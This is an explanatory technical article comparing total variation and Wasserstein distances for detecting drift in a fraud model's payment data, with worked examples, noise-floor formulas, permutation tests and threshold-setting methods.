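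Binning does less harm to W1 than to total variation, because the bin width limits the error. If a program moves every reference payment to the midpoint of its bin, no payment moves by more than half the bin's width, so by the triangle inequality W1 changes by at most that much. Bins €5 wide cause an error of at most €2.50, or €5 if the program bins both windows. But a single very large payment widens equal-width bins, just as it stretches IBM's grid. If it makes each bin €50 wide, the error can reach €25, more than three times the W1 in the four-payment example.

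### The dual form

W1 has another definition that does not mention transport. Consider all functions f of the amount that change by at most one unit when the amount changes by one unit. Mathematicians call these functions 1-Lipschitz. W1 is the largest difference that any of them shows between its averages in the two windows:

W1 = max |average of f in the current window − average of f in the reference window|

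*A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) lists this form alongside the one-dimensional formulas. One half of it is easy to prove. The values of f at x and y differ by at most |x − y|, so the average of f cannot change by more than the average distance the plan moves the mass. The other half, that some function always reaches this limit, follows from a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. In the four-payment example, the amount itself is such a function, since its average rises by €7.50, from €35 to €42.50.

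W1 limits how much the average of a quantity can have changed between the two windows, provided the quantity changes by at most a fixed amount per euro of payment. Suppose the company charges a fee of 2% of each payment, up to a maximum of €5. The fee changes by at most €0.02 per euro, so with a W1 of €7.50 the average fee cannot have changed by more than €0.15.

W1 does not limit how much the average of a quantity that jumps can change. Suppose the company adds a €1 surcharge to payments above €50. If every payment rises from €50.00 to €50.01, W1 is one cent, but the average surcharge rises from zero to €1. Total variation does limit this change, because it is the largest difference between the two windows' averages of any function with values between 0 and 1, including functions that jump.

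### Comparison with the difference in means

The amount is a 1-Lipschitz function, so W1 is at least as large as the difference between the two windows' means. In the sorted formula, the difference in means is the average of the signed gaps between matched payments, while W1 is the average of their absolute values. The two are equal if all the movement is in one direction, as in the four-payment example, where no matched payment falls.

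A simulation in *Mistake 15*, a tutorial on data drift, gives a similar result. It draws 1,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another 1,000 from the same distribution shifted up by 1.5. The true W1 is 1.5 because every quantile rises by that amount. The W1 between the samples is 1.548, and chance differences between samples of this size can easily account for the extra 0.048.

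When payments move in both directions, the difference in means can be zero even though the distribution has changed. Suppose payments of €40 and €60 become €20 and €80. The mean is €50 in both windows, but W1 is (20 + 20)/2 = €20. The distance from €50 is a 1-Lipschitz function that attains this value, since its average rises from €10 to €30.

An operator can use W1 and the change in the mean to work out how much movement went each way. The upward and downward parts add up to W1, and the upward part minus the downward part is the change in the mean. If W1 is €12 and the mean rose by €4, upward movement contributed €8 and downward movement €4.

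### Units and the normed distance

A W1 of €7.50 becomes 750 if the company records amounts in cents, although the payments are the same. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) notes more generally that W1 can change under a transformation that keeps the values in the same order. The dependence on units also makes features hard to compare, since there is no obvious way to tell whether €7.50 in payment amount is a larger shift than 40 days in account age.

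The usual remedy is to divide W1 by the feature's standard deviation in the reference window. The result, the normed Wasserstein distance, is the average movement measured in standard deviations. The reference payments of €20, €30, €40 and €50 have a standard deviation of €11.18, so the normed distance in the four-payment example is 7.5/11.18 = 0.67. Evidently AI counts 0.1 as drift in its experiments, having decided that a change of a tenth of a standard deviation is worth noticing. For these four payments, that is an average movement of €1.12.

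The standard deviation is a poor unit for measuring drift in a skewed feature. Suppose that 99% of payments are €50 and 1% are €5,050. The mean is €100, but the few large payments raise the standard deviation to about €497. If every €50 payment then doubles to €100, W1 is €49.50 and the normed distance (W1 divided by the standard deviation) is 0.0995. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would raise no alarm.

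Evidently AI's experiments show how much the shift needed to reach a threshold of 0.1 can vary between features. To simulate drift, they raise every value by roughly a fixed percentage of the feature's mean. The normed distance for such a shift is that percentage multiplied by the mean and divided by the standard deviation. A feature whose standard deviation is half its mean reaches 0.1 with a shift of 5%. If the standard deviation is five times the mean, as it nearly is in the skewed example, the shift has to be 50%.

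Taking logarithms of the amounts before computing W1 reduces the problem, because doubling an amount then moves it the same distance whatever its size. In the skewed example, the normed distance between the logarithms is about 1.5, far above the threshold. But logarithms require positive amounts, so the company would have to treat refunds and zero payments separately.

A very small standard deviation has the opposite effect. Suppose a subscription service charges €10 a month, and small currency differences give the amounts a standard deviation of €0.02. A price rise of one cent gives a normed distance of 0.5, five times the threshold, although it would hardly matter to a fraud model. If all the reference amounts are identical, the standard deviation is zero and the normed distance is undefined. The operator can set a minimum for the divisor or, for a feature with familiar units such as euros,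 use W1 without dividing it and decide how many euros of average movement would matter.

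## Which changes each distance registers and which it misses

Total variation measures how much probability mass has moved, while the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far it has moved. If 10% of payments rise by €50 to amounts that no payment had before, TV is 0.10 and W1 is €5. If the same payments rise by €500, TV is still 0.10 but W1 is €50.

When a share e of the mass moves a distance L to values not used before, TV is e and W1 is at most e · L. W1 can be smaller because movements in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose half the payments rise from €10 to €31 and the other half fall from €30 to €9. Every payment moves by €21, but the optimal transport plan matches €10 with €9 and €30 with €31, so W1 is only €1. TV can also be smaller than e if the mass moves to values already in use, because the arriving payments may replace others that have left.

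### How much one distance reveals about the other

Let g be the smallest gap between two different values in the data, and D the largest. Then:

g · TV ≤ W1 ≤ D · TV

Gibbs and Su prove both inequalities from the coupling definitions. Two payments drawn from a coupling are either equal or between g and D apart. The best coupling for TV makes them differ with probability TV, so their average distance is at most D · TV. W1 is the smallest average distance over all couplings, so it is also at most D · TV. Under every coupling, the payments differ with probability at least TV and are at least g apart when they differ, so W1 is at least g · TV.

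If all distinct values are one unit apart, g and D are both 1, so W1 equals TV, as stated earlier. *Testing vs Estimation for Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2024) describes this as well known. For payment types, W1 with equal distances between the types therefore gives no information beyond TV.

For payment amounts, the inequalities give only loose bounds. If amounts run from €0 to €10,000 in steps of one cent, a TV of 0.10 is compatible with any W1 from a tenth of a cent to €1,000. If amounts have no upper limit, the same TV puts no upper limit on W1. Gibbs and Su cite an example by Dudley of a distribution with 1/n of its mass at n and the rest at 0. As n grows, the TV between this distribution and one with all its mass at 0 shrinks towards 0, but W1 stays at 1.

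### Shifts of a whole distribution

The table shows what happens when a normally distributed feature moves up without changing shape. W1 is in standard deviations, so it equals the normed distance.

| Shift (standard deviations) | W1 | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

For small shifts, both distances grow roughly in proportion to the shift. TV then levels off as the two distributions stop overlapping. Going from a shift of 5 to 10 adds 5 to W1 but only 0.01 to TV. Either distance would trigger an alarm long before that point, but only W1 shows whether a large shift is still growing.

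NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* reports simulations of this kind, in which the vendor tested methods from its own monitoring library. The reference sample had 1,000 values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The current samples, also of 1,000 values, had means from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1, and NannyML ran 500 trials for each mean. W1 rose in proportion to the shift. The Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence) and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The Hellinger distance followed an S-shaped curve, rising fastest at medium shifts.

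NannyML did not include TV, but TV's behaviour follows from the other results. When two normal distributions have the same standard deviation, the event whose probability differs most between them is "the value is below the midpoint of the two means". The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares the probabilities of events of this form, so its true value in this simulation equals TV.

In a second experiment with the same sample size and number of trials, the mean stayed at 0 and the standard deviation rose from 1 to as much as 10. W1 again grew in proportion to the change. TV is exactly twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic here, because probability mass moves from the centre into both tails. At a standard deviation of 2, the true TV is 0.32 and the true W1 is 0.80. At a standard deviation of 10, the true TV is 0.80 and the true W1 is 7.2.

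NannyML took two samples with no overlap and doubled the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance grew in proportion, while the other measures stayed at their maximum of 1, as total variation distance would.

A data error can easily produce disjoint distributions, which NannyML calls an edge case. If a payment processor starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, payments between €20 and €80 become 2,000 to 8,000. TV is 1, which shows only that something is badly wrong. W1 is 99 times the average payment, which points to a factor of 100.

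### Extreme values

Suppose two windows of 1,000 payments are identical except that one payment is €1,050 instead of €50. W1 is €1, and TV is at most 0.001. W1 would also be €1 if every payment had risen by €1, so W1 alone does not show whether one payment changed or all of them did.

When NannyML moved a single data point to increasingly extreme values, W1 increased in proportion and the other measures did not change. TV with fixed bins would hardly change either.

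Another of its tests compared a normal reference sample with samples from a Cauchy distribution, which looks similar near the centre but occasionally produces enormous values. W1 varied greatly from sample to sample, and more so as the Cauchy distribution widened, while the other measures were much more stable. A Cauchy distribution has no finite mean, so the true W1 is infinite. The W1 between samples depends mostly on their few largest values and does not converge as more data arrive. TV is finite for the same two distributions, about 0.58 at the widest setting tested.

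Wasserstein distances of higher order are even more sensitive to outliers. Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang (2024), in *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions*, consider outliers that make up 1% of the mass and lie one unit from the rest. These can raise W1 to 0.01, W2 to 0.1 and W3 to 0.21. With the single payment of €1,050, W2 is about €32.

NannyML advises against the Wasserstein distance for data that can contain extreme outliers. Even in fraud detection, where an enormous payment may be what the company wants to detect, a simple limit on individual payments would find it sooner and identify it. With only a rise in W1, someone would have to search the whole window for the payment.

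### Changes on a very small scale

TV has the opposite weakness. Tiny movements of many values can raise it to 1, as in the earlier one-cent example. A software update could cause this by storing amounts as 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. An amount of €19.99 then becomes 19.98999977, and every other amount that does not end in 00, 25, 50 or 75 cents also changes slightly. If no payment has one of those endings, the TV between the raw amounts before and after the update is 1. For payments below €10,000, W1 is less than a tenth of a cent.

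Two smooth distributions can be close in W1 but not in TV. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, compare a uniform distribution with one whose density rises and falls in regular waves. As the waves become narrower, W1 approaches 0 but TV does not.

Payment amounts might at first be spread evenly between €0 and €100. Later, amounts with fewer than 50 cents after the whole euros, such as €12.30, become more common, and the density follows a sine wave that repeats every euro. The share of these payments rises from 50% to 82%, so TV is 0.32. W1 is only €0.16, because the mass moves within each euro. With bins one euro wide, TV would be 0.

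### Different shifts with the same reading

Two quite different shifts can have the same W1 or the same TV. In the table below, half the reference payments are €20 and half are €100. Each row describes a possible current window, also split evenly between two amounts.

| Current payments | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| €20 and €120 | 0.5 | €10 |
| €30 and €110 | 1 | €10 |
| €100 and €120 | 0.5 | €50 |

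W1 is the same in the first two rows because moving half the payments by €20 gives the same average change as moving all of them by €10. TV is twice as large in the second row, where no payment has kept its old amount. It is the same in the first and third rows because half the payments in each have kept their old amounts. W1 is five times as large in the third row as in the first because there are no longer any payments of €20.

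NannyML compares distances using distributions with two peaks. In the first pair of cases, one peak moves a long way in one case, and both peaks move half as far in the other. W1 and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic are the same in both cases, but the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances differ. In the second pair, mass moves farther in one case than in the other while the overlap with the reference stays the same, and only W1 increases. TV is one minus the overlap, so it would differ in the first pair and stay the same in the second.

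The two distances can also rank two shifts in opposite orders. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an example that starts from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In one shift, the top 5% of the mass moves down to between 0.90 and 0.95. In the other, the top 4% moves down to between 0 and 0.04. TV is larger for the first shift (0.05 against 0.04), but W1 is about 15 times as large for the second (0.0384 against 0.0025).

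According to the paper, W1 is high when the distributions begin to differ at a low quantile, especially if the difference persists. W1 depends on that persistence, not on where the difference begins. If the lowest 5% of the mass moved up by 0.05, the difference would begin at the lowest quantile, but W1 would again be only 0.0025.

### Categories with and without an order

For unordered categories, NannyML tested L-infinity, the largest change in any single category's share. In one experiment, where one category gradually disappeared while another grew, L-infinity rose in a straight line. TV would have had the same values, because the two measures are equal when only two categories' shares change. The Hellinger distance rose slowly at first, then faster as the category was about to vanish. TV gives no such extra weight to the loss of a category, a weakness that Kifer and colleagues criticise.

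In a test with 200 categories and 7,000 observations per sample, only one category had drifted. L-infinity showed the change clearly, but small chance differences in the other categories obscured it in the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances. TV also adds up those differences, so it would have the same problem.

Some categories have a natural order, such as the shop's star rating, which might be a third input to the fraud model. If 10% of all ratings fall from five stars to four, TV is 0.1 and W1 is 0.1 stars. If the same ratings fall from five stars to one, TV is still 0.1, but W1 is 0.4 stars. These are the lowest and highest possible values of W1 for a TV of 0.1 under the inequalities, because different ratings are at least one star and at most four stars apart.

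An operator can learn more from the two distances together than from either alone. If only the minimum share of ratings has changed, which is TV, those ratings must have moved by at least W1/TV on average. With a W1 of 0.4 and a TV of 0.1, that is four stars, so every changed rating moved from one end of the scale to the other.

W1 for ordered categories is the sum of the absolute changes in the cumulative shares (one star, up to two stars, and so on). Tabri (2026), in *Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks*, interprets it as the smallest average number of boundaries between neighbouring categories that the mass has to cross. This counts all boundaries equally, but the analyst can weight them differently. *Regression models for ordinal compositional data* (2026) suggests basing the weights on knowledge of the subject. If the company believes that one-star shops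 are far worse than two-star shops, it could count the step between them as three units. The fall from five stars to one then gives a W1 of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

The transport plan can also show which categories must have exchanged mass. Tabri applies it to surveys of people in Lebanon about money they received from abroad, before and during the economic crisis that began in 2019. Because each survey sampled different people, the data do not show how any individual's situation changed. Tabri finds strong numerical evidence that every plan with the least movement moves some people from receiving nothing to receiving money regularly, and that none moves people towards receiving it less often.

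*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses both distances to compare language models' answers to 193 survey questions with people's answers. It applies the Wasserstein distance to questions with ordered answers and TV to the others, and averages the results on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator can put W1 on the same scale by dividing it by the largest possible distance. The two falls in star ratings then score 0.025 and 0.1. W1 scaled this way never exceeds TV, so a single threshold for both would be harder to reach with W1.

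### Matching only part of the reference window

TV and W1 both register drift when values in the reference window are missing from the current one. Suppose the reference window covers whole days, with half the payments at €10 around noon and half at €100 in the evening. If the current window covers only noon, it contains only €10 payments, so TV is 0.5 and W1 is €45, although nothing unusual has happened.

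Viehmann (2021) argues in *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* that this problem is common in monitoring. For example, a camera's recent images may all come from one night, while its reference images cover every season. Tests for any difference between the two sets then find one with extreme confidence, even when a person would see no relevant drift. Viehmann proposes the partial Wasserstein distance, which matches the whole current window to only a chosen fraction of the reference window. If that fraction is half, the distance in the noon example is 0, and it rises to €2 if the noon payments then rise to €12.

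To compute it, Viehmann gives the current data a total mass equal to the chosen fraction, here 0.5, and places the remaining 0.5 on an artificial point far from all the data. The optimal plan moves the hardest-to-match reference mass to this point. The program ignores the transport cost of those movements and divides the remaining cost by 0.5.

A fraction of 1 gives the ordinary Wasserstein distance. When there is a single current observation and the fraction covers only one reference observation, the result is the distance to the nearest reference value, which is a simple way to detect outliers. Fractions in between can still reveal a frozen camera that repeatedly sends the same picture, because the copies have to match many different reference images.

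Viehmann tested the method on photographs of ten classes of objects and animals, each of which a neural network had reduced to 32 numbers. The reference sample held 1,000 images and each current sample held 50, drawn from either all ten classes or only one. Blurring the images simulated drift. The full Wasserstein distance produced many false alarms for sharp images from a single class. The partial distance performed relatively well on these samples but often missed weak blur, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 93.6% to 91.1%. It worked better with strong blur, which lowered accuracy to 74.7%. Using the partial matching to weight a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, detected both levels of blur more reliably.

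Partial matching can also hide real changes. If evening payments stop because of a technical failure, a full day's window will contain only €10 payments, and the partial distance will again be 0. Viehmann's version also doesn't protect against outliers in the current window, because it has to match every current observation.

Other versions of the Wasserstein distance leave out a fixed share of the mass from both distributions, which does remove outliers. Raghvendra and colleagues point out that the result violates the triangle inequality and is 0 whenever the distributions differ by less than the omitted share. They propose a metric equal to the smallest share ε that can be left out so that the Wasserstein distance between the remaining mass on each side is at most k · ε. With k = 0, the remaining mass must stay where it is, so the metric equals TV. For very large k, it approaches the Wasserstein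 distance divided by k. Outliers that make up 1% of the mass can add at most 0.01 to the metric. Raghvendra and colleagues found it more accurate than TV, W1 and W2 in searches for similar images in noisy collections, but they did not test it on drift.

A simpler compromise is to choose a tolerance and measure the smallest share of mass that has to move farther than that. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to describe data with both small changes everywhere and large changes in a few places. With a tolerance of €1, the measure is 0 for the change to 32-bit storage and normally 0.10 for a rise of €50 in 10% of payments. With a tolerance of zero, it equals TV. Like TV, it does not show how far beyond the tolerance the mass has moved.

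### Choosing a distance for each feature

Published advice differs and does not settle the choice between TV and W1, so the table below relies on the properties of the two distances. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, list both among five measures for single features but do not explain when to prefer either. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) cites an earlier comparison that recommended the Hellinger distance for data with one or a few features. NannyML suggests the Jensen-Shannon or Wasserstein distance for numeric features, and Jensen-Shannon or L-infinity for categorical features.

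| Kind of feature | Example | Suitable distance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | Payment type | TV | The categories have no natural distances between them |
| Ordered categories | Star rating | W1 on the ranks, with weights if some steps matter more | A fall of four stars counts more than a fall of one |
| Numeric, without extreme values | Customer's age | Normed W1 | It needs no bins and keeps growing when the windows no longer overlap |
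| Numeric and heavy-tailed (a few values are enormous) | Payment amount | TV with fixed bins, or W1 on logarithms | A few enormous payments have much less influence on the result |

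## Sampling noise and the threshold for an alarm

Total variation (TV) and the Wasserstein distance are above zero for almost any two windows, even when there has been no drift. Suppose the true shares of card, transfer and wallet payments are 60%, 30% and 10% in both weeks. A window of 1,000 payments might contain 588 cards, 309 transfers and 103 wallets last week, and 611, 292 and 97 this week. TV is then ½ (0.023 + 0.017 + 0.006) = 0.023. Other pairs of windows would give different values, but none would be negative, so the average, called the noise floor, is also above zero.

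### The noise floor for total variation

In a window of n payments, the share of a type with true probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The difference between two independent windows has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is √(2p(1 − p)/n). In large windows this difference is roughly normal, and a normal variable with mean zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Half the sum over all types gives:

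Expected TV ≈ Σ √(p(1 − p)/(πn))

For the three payment types and n = 1,000, this is (0.490 + 0.458 + 0.300)/56.05 = 0.022. If the windows hold different numbers of payments, m and n, then (1/m + 1/n)/(2π) replaces 1/(πn).

The table gives the noise floor for windows of equal size. The last column is the normed Wasserstein distance for a normally distributed feature, which has a similar formula.

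| Payments per window | TV, three payment types | TV, 10 equal categories | TV, 200 equal categories | Normed W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.25 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.08 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

At 1,000 payments per window, a TV of 0.10 would be strong evidence of drift in the payment types, but with 200 categories it would be unusually low even without drift. An operator can reduce the noise by merging rare categories into one called "other", but the TV will then miss any movement among them.

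The normal approximation fails when most categories have fewer than about one expected payment per window. With 200 categories and 100 payments, it gives 0.80, while a more exact calculation gives 0.67, so the table uses the more exact calculation.

*On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) proves that, for k categories, the average TV between one window and the true distribution is at most ½ √(k/n) (halved here from the paper's figures to fit the 0 to 1 scale). With ten categories and 1,000 payments, this limit is 0.050, and the normal approximation of 0.038 falls below it. *Distributed clustering in partially overlapping feature spaces* (2025) uses the triangle inequality to add such limits for two samples. For two windows of 1,000 payments, the sum is 0.10, nearly twice the actual noise floor of 0.054, so it would be a very lenient threshold.

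The operator also needs to know how far a reading can rise above its average by chance. Changing the type of one payment changes TV by at most 1/n, and Berend and Kontorovich use this to bound how far TV strays from its average. By the same argument, TV between two windows of 1,000 payments exceeds its average by more than 0.055 at most 5% of the time, however many categories there are. More categories therefore raise the noise floor without making readings vary much more around their average.

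### The noise floor for the Wasserstein distance

W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so its noise floor follows from the same reasoning at each amount x. The share of payments up to x has a variance of F(x)(1 − F(x))/n, where F is the true cumulative function. For windows of m and n payments, the average absolute gap at x is therefore about √(2/π) · √(1/m + 1/n) · √(F(x)(1 − F(x))). Adding up the gaps over all amounts gives:

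Expected W1 ≈ √(2/π) · √(1/m + 1/n) · J, where J = ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx

For a normal distribution, J is about 1.61 standard deviations. With 1,000 payments in each window, the expected distance is 0.80 × 0.0447 × 1.61 = 0.058 standard deviations.

In *One-Dimensional Empirical Measures, Order Statistics, and Kantorovich Transport Distances*, Bobkov and Ledoux (2020) prove that the average distance between one window and the true distribution is at most J/√n for every n, and that √n times the distance converges to a random variable with an average of √(2/π) · J. The formula above agrees with this limit when m is so large that the reference window has practically no noise.

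The smaller window contributes most of the noise. If the current window has 100 payments and the reference window 5,000, the noise floor is 0.130 for a normal feature. An unlimited reference window would lower it only to 0.129.

When W1 is measured in standard deviations, J depends fairly little on the shape of the distribution. It is 1.36 for a uniform distribution, 1.57 for an exponential one, and about 1.8 for amounts whose logarithms are normal with standard deviation 1. If a feature has a known range, J is at most half that range, and it reaches this maximum when half the observations lie at each end. Star ratings have a range of four stars, so with 1,000 ratings per window the noise floor is at most about 0.07 stars. *Bounding quantiles of Wasserstein distance between true and empirical measure* (2019) proves a related limit for data with a bounded range, which covers unusually high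 W1 readings as well as the average.

Very heavy tails are a more serious problem. Bobkov and Ledoux show that the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n only if J is finite, and a finite variance is not quite enough to guarantee that. In their example, the probability of a value beyond x falls as x^(−β), with β between 1 and 2. If β is 1.5, the noise shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. This is another reason to take logarithms of payment amounts. Noise also shrinks slowly when W1 compares many features jointly, at a rate of n^(−1/d) for d features if d is at least three. *Quantified Cramér-Wold Continuity Theorem for the Kantorovich Transport Distance* (2024) contrasts this rate with the one-dimensional case.

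Subtracting the noise floor from every reading overcorrects when there is real drift. Suppose the payment shares of cards, transfers and wallets change from (60%, 30%, 10%) to (50%, 30%, 20%), a true TV of 0.10. In windows of 1,000 payments, the fall in cards and the rise in wallets are almost always visible, and chance makes the measured changes too large as often as too small. Only the transfers, whose true share has not changed, push the average up. The average reading is about 0.108, so subtracting the noise floor of 0.022 would give 0.086, which is below the true 0.10.

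### Setting a threshold with a permutation test

An average is not yet a threshold, because readings without drift exceed it nearly half the time. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the one observed. It works with any distance and needs no formula:

1. Compute the distance between the two windows.
2. Pool all the payments and shuffle them.
3. Split them into two groups of the same sizes as the original windows, and compute the distance between the groups.
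4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for instance 1,000.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffled distances at least as large as the original one.

If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, often 0.05, the operator treats the difference as drift. With a level of 0.05, false alarms occur at most about 5% of the time when there is no drift. For the three payment types and windows of 1,000, the TV threshold at that level is about 0.046, roughly twice the noise floor.

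If the reference window holds payments of €10, €12 and €14, and the current window holds €20, €22 and €24, W1 is €10. There are 20 ways to divide the six payments into two labelled groups of three. Only the original division and the same division with the labels swapped give a distance as large as €10, so the permutation p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Windows of three payments can therefore never give a p-value of 0.05 or less, even when their values do not overlap. With four payments in each window, complete separation gives 2/70 = 0.029.

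The number of shuffles in a permutation test limits the precision of its p-value. Seldon's *alibi_detect.utils.statstest* provides a permutation test that accepts any distance and runs 100 shuffles by default. With 100 shuffles, the estimate of a true p-value of 0.05 will typically fall between 0.03 and 0.07. With 1,000, the typical error falls to 0.007.

### Setting a threshold from past windows

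Instead of shuffling payments, the company can compute the distances between past windows from a period when the model worked well, and set the threshold at a high percentile of those distances. They include ordinary week-to-week variation, which shuffling removes. If the company counts that variation as normal, this threshold is more realistic.

Estimating an extreme percentile requires a long history. If nothing changes and the readings are independent, a new reading has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all 20 past readings, so a threshold set at the largest of those 20 has a false-alarm rate of just under 5%. To get one false alarm a year with daily checks, the company would need 364 past readings, all from stable days. Any drift during those days would raise the threshold and could hide similar drift later.

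NannyML's *Thresholds* describes a method that needs less history. The library divides the reference data into chunks, computes the distance for each, and sets the threshold at the mean of these distances plus three standard deviations. If the distances were normally distributed, a stable feature would exceed the threshold about once in 740 checks. Without drift, the distances have a longer right tail than a normal distribution, so false alarms will be somewhat more frequent.

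The distances for reference chunks are also biased slightly low, because NannyML usually compares each chunk with the whole reference set, which includes that chunk. If a chunk makes up a tenth of the reference data, its expected distance is about 10% lower than that of a new window of the same size. Using more chunks reduces this bias and improves the estimate of the standard deviation.

### Setting a fixed number

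A fixed threshold is the easiest to explain, and the company can set it at the smallest change that would matter to it. But a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the noise floor, so it works only when the windows are large enough to keep that floor below the threshold.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, demonstrates this with the population stability index. The experiment used a public dataset on income with 14 features. It simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data, and repeated this with five random seeds. With ten bins and the customary threshold of 0.2, the average number of days with a false alarm was:

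| Records per day | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

Singh did not test TV or W1, but according to the formula, TV should have the same kind of problem. With ten equal bins and a very large reference window, the noise floor is 0.17 for 50 records and 0.085 for 200. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would therefore raise an alarm on most days when the batch has 50 records.

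### Statistical significance and the size of a change

A p-value shows how surprising a distance would be without drift, not how large the drift is. As the windows grow, the noise floor falls towards zero and smaller changes become significant. With a million payments per window, the noise floor of the normed W1 is 0.0018 for a normal feature. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations would be clearly detectable, but few companies would retrain a model because of it.

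Evidently AI also tested the effect of sample size in its experiments with simulated drift. It took three numeric features from public datasets: one with several peaks, one with a long right tail and one with outliers. It drew two samples of equal size from each feature and shifted one sample up by about 0.5% of the mean. The samples ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 records, with 100 repeats at each size.

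The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which flagged drift when its p-value fell below 0.05, detected even this small change once the samples exceeded about 100,000 records. The population stability index, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Jensen-Shannon distance, each with a threshold of 0.1, barely responded to it at any sample size. The normed W1 was too high in small samples and stabilized above about 100,000 records.

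The noise-floor formula explains the result for W1. If a feature's standard deviation is half its mean, a shift of 0.5% of the mean is 0.01 standard deviations. With 1,000 records per sample, the measured W1 for a normally distributed feature averages about 0.058 standard deviations, nearly all of it noise. With a million records per sample, it is close to the true value of 0.01.

Evidently AI, a software vendor, concludes from its own test that W1 is a good compromise between the "way-too-sensitive" Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and less sensitive measures. But the decision rules differed as well as the distances, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used a p-value and the others used a fixed threshold. In large samples, a permutation test on W1 would also flag tiny shifts, while a fixed limit on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would not. The experiment, which did not include TV, is therefore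 more informative about thresholds than about which distance to use.

The company could combine the two kinds of rule and raise an alarm only if the p-value is below its chosen level and the distance is above the smallest change that matters. The first condition prevents false alarms in small windows, and the second prevents alarms about trivial changes in large ones.

### Many features and repeated checks

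A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. With 20 independent features and no drift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Even a single feature, tested daily at the 5% level, will produce about 18 false alarms a year. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a year without any is almost impossible.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features, each p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even if the features are correlated. However, real drift then has to be larger before the monitor detects it. The permutation test also needs more shuffles. The original division should count as one of them, so with 100 random shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and no feature could ever trigger an alarm.

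The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a milder correction than Bonferroni. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The method sorts the p-values of k features from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 · i/k. It flags every feature up to the last one that falls within its limit. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method flags the first three. Bonferroni would flag only the first, because its limit is 0.01 for all five.

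Singh reports in the abstract that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. In both cases, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test averaged at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should have raised at least one false alarm on about half the days, so the software may already have applied a correction in the "uncorrected" runs. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of the correction's effect.

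For a monitor that runs indefinitely, it is often more practical to set an acceptable rate of false alarms than to limit the chance of having any. The fraud model has two inputs, so daily checks produce 60 tests in a 30-day month. A significance level of 1/60, or 0.017, gives an average of one false alarm a month. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5% would require a level of 0.05/730, or about 0.00007.

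Farran proposes a method that limits the chance of a false alarm however long monitoring runs. It resembles a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets on where each new observation will fall relative to earlier ones. The alarm sounds if the balance reaches 20 units. Without drift, each bet leaves the balance unchanged on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Because the time of the change is unknown, the method divides the starting money among bets that begin at different times.

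Farran's version monitors whether a model's predicted probabilities still fit the outcomes, so it needs labels. But the bets use only the ranks of successive numbers, and a company could apply them to payment amounts instead. The bets would then replace the distance between windows as the alarm rule, though TV or W1 could still measure the size of the change afterwards. In Farran's simulations, the method detected drift about as often as the best standard detectors but took much longer when the drift affected only some regions of the data.

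### Payments that are correlated in time

The noise-floor formulas and the permutation test both assume that payments are independent. According to SciPy, its permutation test assumes that all the data are randomly sampled from the same distribution. But payments that arrive close together are often similar, for example because one customer buys several tickets or a shop holds a sale.

Suppose payments always arrive in runs of four with the same amount. A window of 1,000 payments then has only 250 independent amounts, and the noise floor for W1 doubles, from 0.058 to 0.115 for a normal feature. The permutation test breaks up the runs when it shuffles individual payments, so its shuffled distances still average about 0.058, and the test would flag many ordinary readings as drift.

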